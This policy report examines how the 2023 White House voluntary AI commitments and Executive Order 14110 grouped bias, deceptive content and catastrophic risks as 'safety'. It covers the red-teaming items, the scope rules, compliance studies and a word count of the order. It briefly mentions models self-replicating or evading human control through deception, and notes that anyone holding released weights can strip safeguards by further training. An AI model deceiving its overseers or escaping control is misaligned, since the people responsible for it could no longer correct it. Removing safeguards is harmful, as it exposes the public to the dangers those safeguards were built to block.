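# How the 2023 US voluntary AI commitments and Executive Order 14110 grouped bias with catastrophic risk

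## What "AI safety" meant in Washington before July 2023

In 2023 the administration of US President Joe Biden issued two documents on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 July it announced the voluntary commitments, eight non-binding pledges by seven AI companies. On 30 October the White House issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a long set of instructions to federal agencies, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Both documents used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to cover discrimination and deceptive content as well as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

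In this report, "bundling" means placing bias, deceptive content and catastrophic risks in one document, under one heading or in one test, and calling all of it "safety". The practice became politically important later, when critics began to argue that "AI safety" was a cover for censorship. When officials drafted the 2023 documents, the word "safety" already had several meanings in Washington, and four earlier government texts had sorted AI's harms in different ways.

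### Two kinds of harm

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes a hiring tool that learned the features of a company's employees, most of whom were men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". This can happen without anyone writing a rule against women, because such a program looks for what current employees have in common and gives lower scores to applicants who lack it.

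The usual term is algorithmic discrimination, which means that an automated system treats people worse without justification because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It was happening well before 2023, it affects people through individual decisions, and an auditor with the right data can measure it. The same white paper describes a pricing model that was much more likely to charge applicants higher rates for refinancing a student loan if they had attended a historically Black college. The gap remained after controlling for other credit-related factors.

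Catastrophic risk, the risk of mass harm, had no such record to audit. Someone without training in biology who wants to make a dangerous pathogen has to choose an organism, obtain materials and work out what went wrong when a step fails. Experts rely on experience to do this. The worry is that a general-purpose AI model could take the expert's place by answering one question after another. In the October order, the White House described this as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Catastrophic risk also includes major cyberattacks and AI that evades human control. In 2023 there was no known mass-casualty attack built with a chatbot's help, so the evidence had to come from testing what models could do.

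The remedies also differ. A company can retrain a biased hiring tool or go back to human reviewers, and a rejected applicant may be able to sue. Such remedies are of little use after an epidemic, so developers of a model that could help someone make weapons have to take precautions early, such as testing it before release, having it refuse certain requests, and protecting its files from theft.

Deceptive content fits neither description neatly. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it, and disinformation is false content spread in order to deceive. AI matters to both because it makes synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that algorithms generate or significantly alter) cheap to produce. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most ordinary falsehoods, though not fraud, defamation or perjury. In *United States v. Alvarez*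 (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military honours. Repeating a mistaken rumour about a vaccine or an election is usually legal, so an official who tries to reduce misinformation is targeting at least some lawful speech.

Rules about weapons mostly avoid this difficulty. Building a biological weapon is a crime, and step-by-step help to someone who plans to use one has little claim to protection as speech. But a microbiology textbook is lawful speech, and a crude filter would block it.

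People use the word "bias" for both conduct and expression. A biased loan denial is conduct, which civil rights law has governed for decades. But when a chatbot writes a paragraph of stereotypes, it is producing text, and a government demand that it write something else would target expression. Much of the later dispute depends on which kind of bias a reader has in mind.

### Three uses of the word "safety"

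The phrase "AI safety" came mainly from researchers who worked on catastrophic risk. They studied how to make a very capable system pursue the goals its builders intend, and how to tell before release whether it is dangerous. The field was small for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

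A different research community studied how automated systems were already affecting people through hiring, policing and facial recognition errors. Its members more often spoke of fairness, accountability or ethics, and when they did say "safe" they tended to mean safe for the people affected by a system's decisions. Many of them distrusted talk of extinction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known paper criticizing large language models, responded to the pause letter within days. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Researchers concerned about extinction replied, in effect, that a biased loan model cannot kill millions of people and that very few scientists were working on the systems that might.

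Even so, the two camps wanted several of the same things from government: testing before release, disclosure of what a model can and cannot do, and access for outside researchers. An official could satisfy both with a single clause, which is probably the most innocent explanation for grouping bias with catastrophic risk.

"Trust and safety" was an older, more commercial phrase that internet companies used for the departments that write and enforce rules about what users may post. Those departments dealt with fraud, spam, harassment and images of child abuse, and from the late 2010s increasingly with false claims about elections and then about Covid-19. A congressional aide who had spent years on disputes over Facebook and Twitter would have understood "safety team" to mean the people who took posts down. AI companies also hired from this profession. Dave Willner, who led trust and safety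 at OpenAI until July 2023, had earlier worked on content rules at Facebook.

### The texts that the 2023 documents inherited

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022. The Axios article *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) described US regulation of AI at the time as minimal or nonexistent. The Blueprint's five principles cover safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. They apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. This civil rights test shaped the choice of harms, and the text of the principles does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

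The Blueprint put safety and discrimination under separate headings, but its safety heading covered a wide range of harms. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's examples included a hospital model that predicted sepsis badly and wore out staff with false alarms, a tracking device that stalkers had used on their victims, and apps that make fake nude images of real people. In another example, an automated moderation system silenced Black social media users who had quoted racist messages to criticise them, because it could not tell the criticism from the original. The office therefore treated the wrongful removal of speech as a safety failure, which is striking given what critics would later say about "safety".

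The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, took a more orderly approach. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published on 26 January, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its umbrella word is "trustworthy", and under it stand seven characteristics:

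- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST took its definition of "safe" from an engineering standard, which requires that a system not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. None of the three camps described above used the word in quite that way. NIST put bias under "fair" and distinguished systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive bias, noting that each can arise without any intent to discriminate. It included catastrophic risks in a passage on priorities, as one of the conditions in which an organisation should stop development and deployment until it can manage the danger, but did not say there what such a catastrophe might be. NIST also warned against sacrificing one desirable characteristic for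 another, and considered a highly secure but unfair system undesirable.

One way to read the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" is through NIST's definitions, under which a discriminatory lending model is not trustworthy but may well be safe and secure. A reader who did not know NIST's framework would have had no reason to draw that distinction.

On 16 February 2023 Biden signed *Executive Order 14091*, an order on racial equity across the federal government. Only a few lines of it concern AI. They directed agencies to use AI in ways that advance equity, to consult their civil rights offices about it, and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. Bias and discrimination are the only AI harms the order names. Data & Society, a research institute among those that had been pressing for attention to algorithmic discrimination, welcomed the connection between automated decisions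 and civil rights in *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI* (2023).

The last of the four texts came closest to grouping bias with catastrophic risk. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) set priorities for federally funded research. It was published on 23 May by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies. Its Strategy 3 chapter, on ethical, legal and societal questions, covers bias, deepfakes and the manipulation of social media. Strategy 4, on safety and security, contains a short paragraph on long-term risks, including "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. The paragraph also mentions specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task its designers intended.

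Bias also appears in Strategy 4. Discussing large models, the National Science and Technology Council included concerns about bias, accuracy and functionality among "safety and security concerns". It could do so because it had defined safety very broadly, as guarding against a system producing new harm. The council called its usage consistent with NIST's, which is hard to accept because a rejected job application is a new harm but doesn't endanger anyone's life, health or property in the ordinary sense. So two months before the voluntary commitments, a federal document already described bias as a safety concern, about a page away from a mention of human extinction. This is weak evidence of a wider shift, since the phrase appears in a subordinate clause of a research agenda and most of what the council wrote about bias is in the other chapter.

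The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organisations, listed all four texts together as measures to reduce the risks of AI. It did so in its *OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments*, which concerned the Office of Management and Budget's draft rules on how agencies use AI themselves. The White House drew a narrower connection in the October order. It cited the Blueprint, the NIST framework and the racial equity order as earlier steps under the order's principle on equity and civil rights, which is separate from its principle that AI must be "safe and secure".

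### What each type of document can compel

None of this created a rule that AI companies had to obey. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated at the front of the Blueprint that the document was non-binding and did not constitute US government policy. Congress directed NIST to produce its framework through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but organisations are free to ignore it.

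A voluntary pledge is weaker still in one respect, because the company that makes it can also abandon it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, observed that the White House had given no method for holding companies to the July commitments. Its statement, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), called on Congress and regulators for enforceable rules instead. A company that breaks a public promise does take some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. But the commission would have to bring a case and prove it.

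An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies have to follow it, within limits that the order itself usually spells out. The racial equity order, for example, was subject to existing law and available money, only encouraged independent agencies to comply, and gave nobody a right to sue over it. A president can use an order to control private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already provides that power. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order. The next president can cancel an order by signing another.

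A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, but it can bind private companies, impose penalties and outlast the administration that backed it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, whether a clerk or an algorithm makes the decision. In 2023 Congress had passed no comparable law on the safety of AI models, so the White House had to rely on persuading companies and directing its own agencies.

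### Dates, October 2022 to November 2023

- **4 October 2022:** The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy releases the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **26 January 2023:** NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework.
- **16 February 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14091 on racial equity.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause.
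- **23 May 2023:** The White House releases the updated research plan.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- **21 July 2023:** The White House announces the voluntary commitments of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

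## The July 2023 voluntary commitments, item by item

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the text of the pledges in a short introduction and a numbered list. It groups the eight pledges under three headings: Safety, Security and Trust. The introduction's paragraph on safety puts "societal risks" beside biological and cybersecurity risks, although anyone who knew NIST's framework would expect to find weapons under Safety and bias under Trust. Its paragraph on trust then names "bias and discrimination". The numbered list follows the same pattern.

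| Commitment | Heading | Catastrophic risk | Bias | Deceptive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Safety | Weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication | "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" | None by name |
| 2. Sharing information | Safety | "Dangerous or emergent capabilities" | "Societal risks", without the word bias | None by name |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Security | Theft or leaks of models | None | None |
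| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Security | "Unsafe behaviors", not specified | None | None |
| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | Trust | None | None | Watermarks and provenance |
| 6. Public reports | Trust | Dangerous capabilities | "Fairness and bias" | None by name |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Trust | "AI safety research", not specified | "Harmful bias and discrimination" | None by name |
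| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | Trust | Use of AI against cyber threats | None | None |

### Bias in the safety tests

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. In commitment 1 the companies promised to do this with their own staff and with independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to five matters:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making weapons easier to design or acquire
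- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- the effects of letting a model use tools and interact with other systems, including control of physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination"

The first four are catastrophic risks or possible early signs of them. The fifth comes from the civil rights tradition of the Blueprint, but the White House listed it with the others under the heading Safety and didn't mark it as a different sort of problem. No other passage in the commitments groups the harms so plainly. The October order mixes them in a similar way in its definition of red-teaming, which mentions discriminatory outputs.

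The tests have little in common. To test for weapons risk, a biologist might pose as a novice, ask the model for help with successive stages of a project, and judge whether the answers go beyond what a search engine would turn up. Even one usable answer to a hard question is a bad result. A bias tester is more likely to submit hundreds of almost identical prompts, changing only a name or a pronoun, and compare the averages, because one odd answer could be chance. The White House asked for a "multi-faceted" testing regime, which leaves room for both methods, but it set no pass mark for either. It also did not say whether testers should look for unequal decisions, such as lower scores for women's résumés, or for offensive text.

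Elsewhere in the list, officials wrote as if safety and bias were separate subjects. Under commitment 2, companies would join a forum to develop standards on "red-teaming, safety, and societal risks", an odd phrase if societal risks are part of safety. Under commitment 6, their public reports would contain safety evaluations and, separately, a discussion of effects on fairness and bias. Companies could hold back findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. A detailed account of how a model helped with a toxin, for example, could be useful to a poisoner. The exception didn't cover bias, and it hardly needed to, because reporting that a model prefers male applicants gives nobody a weapon. So whoever drafted commitment 6 understood that the two harms need different handling, even though commitment 1 lists them together.

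The title of commitment 7 promises research on societal risks, including how to avoid "harmful bias and discrimination", but in the text beneath it the companies only recognise that avoiding bias is important. They commit more generally to "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing AI safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks. A company could do all of that without funding any research on bias. "Trust and safety" is a long-standing name for content moderation departments, and here it appears under a heading about discrimination. It also appears in commitment 2, next to dangerous capabilities, and the White House defined it in neither place. The phrase is the closest the commitments come to addressing what people may post.

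### Deceptive content

Commitment 5, on marking AI-generated audio and visual content, is the closest the document comes to addressing misinformation and disinformation, though the document uses neither word. The companies agreed to develop watermarking, provenance data, or both, along with tools that let people check whether a given company's system produced a piece of content. A watermark is a signal embedded in the file, often detectable only by software. Provenance data records where the file came from and what produced it.

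The White House made this pledge narrow. It excludes text, content that people can easily tell from reality, and voices that are recognisably artificial, such as those of AI assistants. The mark has to identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. The pledge does not require anyone to judge whether the content is true, so a fake recording of a candidate and a realistic picture for a birthday card would get the same mark, and the company could let people share both.

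The White House published the commitments with a fact sheet, which probably reached more readers than the list did. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves its wording in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet describes the red-teaming in commitment 1 as "security testing" that guards against biosecurity and cybersecurity risks as well as AI's "broader societal effects". This version of the testing item doesn't mention bias, and "broader societal effects" is even vaguer than the phrase it replaced. The fact sheet also gives watermarking a purpose missing from commitment 5, to reduce "the dangers of fraud and deception". Much deception, unlike fraud, is lawful speech, but both versions propose only to label content.

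The fact sheet goes further on bias than the commitments do. It describes the "insidiousness and prevalence" of bias and related dangers, and says the companies promise to release AI that mitigates them. Commitment 7 contains no promise about products as definite as this. When more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated the July fact sheet almost word for word, but replaced "insidiousness" with "potential magnitude". It also expanded a promise to "keep Americans safe" into one to keep them safe "and protect their rights". Both changes may be ordinary editing, though the second treats safety and rights as separate things.

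*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press report, used the missing word when it listed AI's ability to "trick people and spread disinformation" among the dangers that had caused public concern. *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI* (Bartz, 2023), a Reuters report, said the July pledges were meant to keep AI's power from being used for "destructive purposes". Someone who read only the first article could reasonably have concluded that the companies had promised to address disinformation, while someone who read only the second would have thought of weapons.

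### Which models the pledges covered

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so no generative model on the market was covered on the day of the announcement. This limit applies to the five commitments on red-teaming, protecting weights, rewarding people who report flaws, watermarking and public reports. The other three, on information sharing, societal research and society's challenges, are general pledges that aren't limited to particular models.

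The rule makes sense for catastrophic risk. If GPT-4 could not give a novice much help with a pathogen, the worry was about its successors, and testing the most powerful new models first would be a good use of scarce experts. The rule suits bias poorly, because a model does not need to be unusually powerful to treat people unfairly. The Blueprint's examples, such as the hiring tool and the student loan model, were narrow systems, not frontier AI. Bias testing and weapons testing therefore applied to the same few future products, which were the right ones for weapons testing. Although bias was on the list, the systems that had already discriminated against people were not covered.

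It is also unclear what "current" meant. If it meant July 2023, every later model that beat GPT-4 was in scope. If it meant the day of each release, a company that was always slightly behind the leader would never have had to test anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the eight companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to the committing company's own most advanced model. The new wording covered companies behind the frontier, but it still left out existing models and narrow systems.

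### Signatures and enforcement

The eight September signatories were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, and brought the total to sixteen. The later signatories were a mixed group. Palantir, for instance, mainly sells data analysis software and was not known to develop frontier models, yet it made essentially the same promise as OpenAI to guard the weights of unreleased ones. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the file that holds them can run the model.)

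No government body could directly enforce the commitments. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September described them as a bridge to government action. The companies stated that they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They agreed to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures and to issue a report with each significant new model in scope, but not to publish evidence about how they protected model weights or what they told governments. There was no auditor and no deadline for showing results. The commitments were weaker than the executive order, but they stayed in place after Trump revoked it, according to Wang and colleagues.

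### First reactions

The first critics complained mostly about enforcement. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), six researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the July fact sheet almost line by line. Paul Scharre, its executive vice president, called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Tim Fist thought the signatures were meaningful because the seven companies included most of those able to build frontier systems, but he wanted a way for the companies to prove they had kept the commitments. He also warned that the scope rule left out narrow systems and anything no more capable than GPT-4.

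The fact sheet said that companies would release model weights only when intended and when security risks are considered. Scharre saw a "gaping hole" in this line, since a company may intend to release the weights to everybody. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 days earlier, and Scharre wrote that a version without safeguards was online within a day. A person who has the weights can remove safeguards by training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour its makers tried to suppress. Caleb Withers regretted that the watermarking pledge left out text, but noted that paraphrasing can defeat a text watermark.

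None of the six remarked on the fact sheet's two items on fairness and bias. Michael Depp came closest to discussing whether the harms belong together, in commenting on the testing pledge. Depp called the listed risks "intersectional", argued that testers would need very broad expertise, and described the risks as existing problems to which people were now adding AI. This is a practical argument for keeping the harms together, but Depp did not address the self-replicating model, which is not an existing problem.

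Some advocates of regulation also wanted the companies held more accountable. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, told reporters that many technology companies had not kept voluntary promises in the past. O'Brien and Miller also reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing highly capable models, and that some smaller rivals feared only rich companies could afford to comply with such rules. None of these early critics called the commitments a route to censorship or objected to putting bias and biological weapons in one list.

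### What the companies did

A year later, assessments were mixed. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, Merve Hickok, a lecturer there who works on AI and democracy, saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products but far too little protection of rights more broadly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* covered the safety commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the laboratories for the project AI Lab Watch, told the newsletter that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Grant Fergusson of EPIC pointed out that even where companies claimed to have red-teamed thoroughly, outsiders didn't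 know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for.

In the fullest check, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and scored all sixteen companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. A zero means that the team did not find enough public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise and still scored zero on it. The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

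The team credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with covering all five matters in their red-teaming. The other large developers fell short on matters other than bias. Google had tested for weapons risks and societal risks, but the team found no sign that it had tested for the effects of tool use. The team found no testing of tool use or self-replication by Amazon or Meta, and no testing of self-replication by Microsoft. The matters most often missing were the ones closest to loss of human control. Nvidia was an exception, because its published testing did not adequately cover weapons or cyber capabilities.

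Public reporting allows a more direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues scored the two kinds of harm separately. To get credit for safety evaluations, a company had to report on severe dangers such as weapons or child safety; tests for toxic language and bias were not enough. Five companies qualified: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Seven got credit for reporting on societal risks "such as fairness and bias": the same companies except Meta, plus Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. Half of the sixteen companies got credit for neither. Bias has a slight lead, but of only two companies, and the researchers justified OpenAI's point on societal risks by citing its assessment of weapons risks and of effects on different occupations, without mentioning bias.

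The results for security were worse. Eleven companies had no public evidence of any of the three practices for protecting model weights. The average for that commitment was 17%, or 23% if Palantir gets full marks by default for not developing frontier models. Only Anthropic had evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. Some of this silence may be prudent, since describing defences in detail helps attackers. The commitment on outside reporting of flaws averaged 34%. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for it, whereas Stein-Perlman had told Transformer that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with the models themselves.

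Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment. It is hard to know how much the White House contributed to any of these scores, because several companies had commercial reasons to do these things anyway and the study has no baseline from before July 2023.

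The 55% average for commitment 7 covers what the team scored from the commitment's text, which was trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and child protection, but not the bias research named in the title. Adobe had published research on fairness but got no credit for it under AI safety research, because the team did not consider it safety research. Apple did get that credit, and the example cited for it is a paper on making language models less toxic. If academics with a written rubric counted toxicity research but not fairness research, the companies could have defined safety research in almost any way.

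Wang and colleagues also reintroduced misinformation, a word that does not appear in the commitments. To pass on trust and safety teams, a company needed a team with the resources and authority to address risks "such as bias and misinformation", and only Google and Inflection passed. Amazon got its point for reporting on societal risks because it had described tests for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism.

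## Where Executive Order 14110 joined the harms and where it kept them apart

Three months after the first companies signed the voluntary commitments, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered most of the same harms at far greater length. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) counts just under 20,000 words and 136 tasks for federal officials. Only two executive orders have been longer, both on the manual for military trials. The paper is House subcommittee testimony by Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who opposed the order. The order puts harms such as bias and biological weapons together mostly in its title, statement of purpose and definitions, while its instructions to officials mostly keep them apart.

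### Different headings and different officials

The White House put safety and security in section 4 and gave most of that work to the departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense. Energy had to develop tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or endanger critical infrastructure. Homeland Security had to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. The president's science office had to draw up a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, because someone who designed a pathogen with a chatbot's help would still need the genetic material. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in section 4.

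Section 7, on equity and civil rights, assigned work to mostly different agencies. The attorney general had to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days and, within a year, report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The Department of Labor had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring software, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had to publish guidance on the software landlords use to screen tenants. Much of this concerns discrimination that statutes such as the Fair Housing Act already forbid. Section 7 contains nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

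A few offices worked on both subjects. Homeland Security, for instance, consulted on the criminal justice report. But neither section required officials to assess discrimination and weapons risk together.

The separation is sharpest in section 3(k), which defines a dual-use foundation model. The order's main duty on companies applied to developers of these models. A model has to meet five conditions:

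- its developer trained it on broad data
- it generally learned by self-supervision, for example by predicting the next word of a text, without people labelling each example
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights
- people can apply it in a wide range of contexts
- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

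The White House gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through "deception or obfuscation". Deception here means a model misleading the people who oversee it, not fake news or forged videos.

The examples in the definition follow the words "such as", so the list is open, and someone could argue that a model very good at mass-producing propaganda endangers national security. Bias is much harder to fit in, because the definition covers dangerous tasks that a model performs well, and a biased model, such as a hiring program that marks down women, is performing its task badly. The White House also specified that a model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. This rule makes sense for a dangerous ability that a user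 might unlock, but it would be odd for a bias that the developer had already fixed.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised this part of the order at a hearing in December 2023. He was "particularly impressed" by the attention to models that could produce biological agents, cyber weapons or other catastrophic hazards, according to the hearing transcript (House Oversight Committee, *White House Policy on AI*, 2024). Republicans had invited him, so at this stage some of the order's likely critics could recognise and welcome the narrow definition.

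### Where the harms come together

The phrase "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" appears in the order's title and again in section 4, on safety and security, which requires NIST to write guidance for developing such systems. Under NIST's own framework, a trustworthy system is also fair, so the phrase brought fairness into that section without naming it.

Section 1, which states the order's purpose and gives no instructions, is more explicit. It warns that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "societal harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation". The same sentence also lists lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Semicolons separate these groups, and the White House did not call bias or disinformation a safety problem here. But the next paragraph promises to govern AI "safely and responsibly", and a casual reader would take the whole list as the reason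 for everything that follows.

Section 3(d) groups the harms in one test by defining red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unexpected behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. The White House did not explain what a discriminatory output is. A lower score for a woman's résumé would surely count, and a paragraph of stereotypes might. The definition imposes no requirement by itself, but it applies wherever the order mentions AI red-teaming, including the clause on what companies must report.

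Section 4.5 of the order also places deceptive content under safety and security. The order's definition of synthetic content includes text, which the voluntary commitments had left out of their watermarking pledge. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways of tracing, labelling and detecting such content, and another 180 to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies operate, then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label the content they publish. If every office had taken until its deadline, the last step would have fallen in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

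Section 4.5 did not require companies to label content or anyone to judge whether it was true. The only material it aimed to stop AI from producing was sexual imagery of children and intimate imagery of real people who had not consented. For everything else, the stated aim was to let Americans tell when AI had generated it. The White House treated synthetic content as a safety matter, but its remedy was information about where the content came from.

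Section 8 joined bias and safety in a way that is easier to defend. It required the Department of Health and Human Services to set up an "AI safety program" to record clinical errors caused by AI, including harm to patients "through bias or discrimination". If a skin cancer detector trained mostly on pictures of pale skin misses tumours on dark skin, its bias is a physical danger, and the detector would be unsafe even by NIST's engineering definition.

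Some supporters saw the order's breadth as a strength. At a second hearing, in March 2024, the Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, granted that the order might look like "a variety of issues packaged into one". Turner Lee said this was intentional and called the result a "whole-of-government approach", according to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Turner Lee was an outside expert, so the remark is better evidence of how supporters read the order than of what its drafters intended.

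### Safeguards for the government's own chatbots

Section 10.1(b)(viii)(B) calls for recommendations on testing and safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. Out of context, this is easy to misread as a list of things chatbots may not say. Much inflammatory or misleading speech is lawful, yet the list includes "unsafe" as though it were the same sort of fault.

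But section 10 is about federal agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget would write the recommendations for those agencies. If the Social Security Administration put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about pensions, the advice would concern what that chatbot told claimants. A government can generally decide what its own services say. This item was also only advisory. A nearby clause, 10.1(b)(iv), called for "required" practices where an agency's use of AI affects people's "rights or safety", which again names the two concerns separately.

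Companies could still have felt some effect through federal purchasing. The White House also asked for recommendations on checking vendors' claims and for a way to bring AI contracts into line with the guidance. A developer that wanted federal customers might have found it cheaper to change its general product than to maintain a separate government version. Chilson pointed out that parts of the order would affect firms selling software to agencies. A company with no interest in government contracts could have ignored this pressure.

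### Counting the words

The word "disinformation" occurs once in the whole order, and "misinformation" does not occur at all. "Bias" or "biases" occurs nine times.

| Place in the order | Words | What the passage does | New duty on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | "Disinformation" once, "bias" once | States the purpose | None |
| Section 2(d) | "Bias" once | Sets out a principle on civil rights | None |
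| Section 2(e) | "Bias" once | Promises to enforce consumer law and add safeguards | None |
| Section 7.3(b) | "Bias" twice, "biases" once | Encourages two regulators to consider rules on lending and property valuation | None unless a regulator acts |
| Section 8(b)(i)(C) | "Bias" twice | Lists topics for a health department plan | None unless the department regulates |
| Section 8(b)(iv)(A) | "Bias" once | Sets up a record of clinical errors | None |

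So none of the ten occurrences directly binds a private company. Section 7.3(b) comes closest. In it, the White House only encouraged the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider, "as they deem appropriate", requiring the firms they regulate to check their lending models for bias. Any such requirement would have depended on powers the agencies already had. AGORA classes the order as a whole as applying primarily to the government.

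The word "disinformation", which later troubled critics most, appears in the order's statement of purpose but in none of its instructions. Counting words is a crude method, though. "Discriminatory" in the definition of red-teaming mattered more to AI developers than all nine uses of "bias", and the "misleading" and "deceptive" outputs in section 10 cover much of what people mean by misinformation.

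### What one company would have had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order applied most directly to AI developers. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to develop them. The reporting threshold for general-purpose models was 10²⁶ training operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

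A separate threshold covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note on the reporting duty, gives the top speed of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, as 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,000 H100s to reach the threshold. Such a cluster running at full speed would train the example model in about 23 days, though real training runs are slower.

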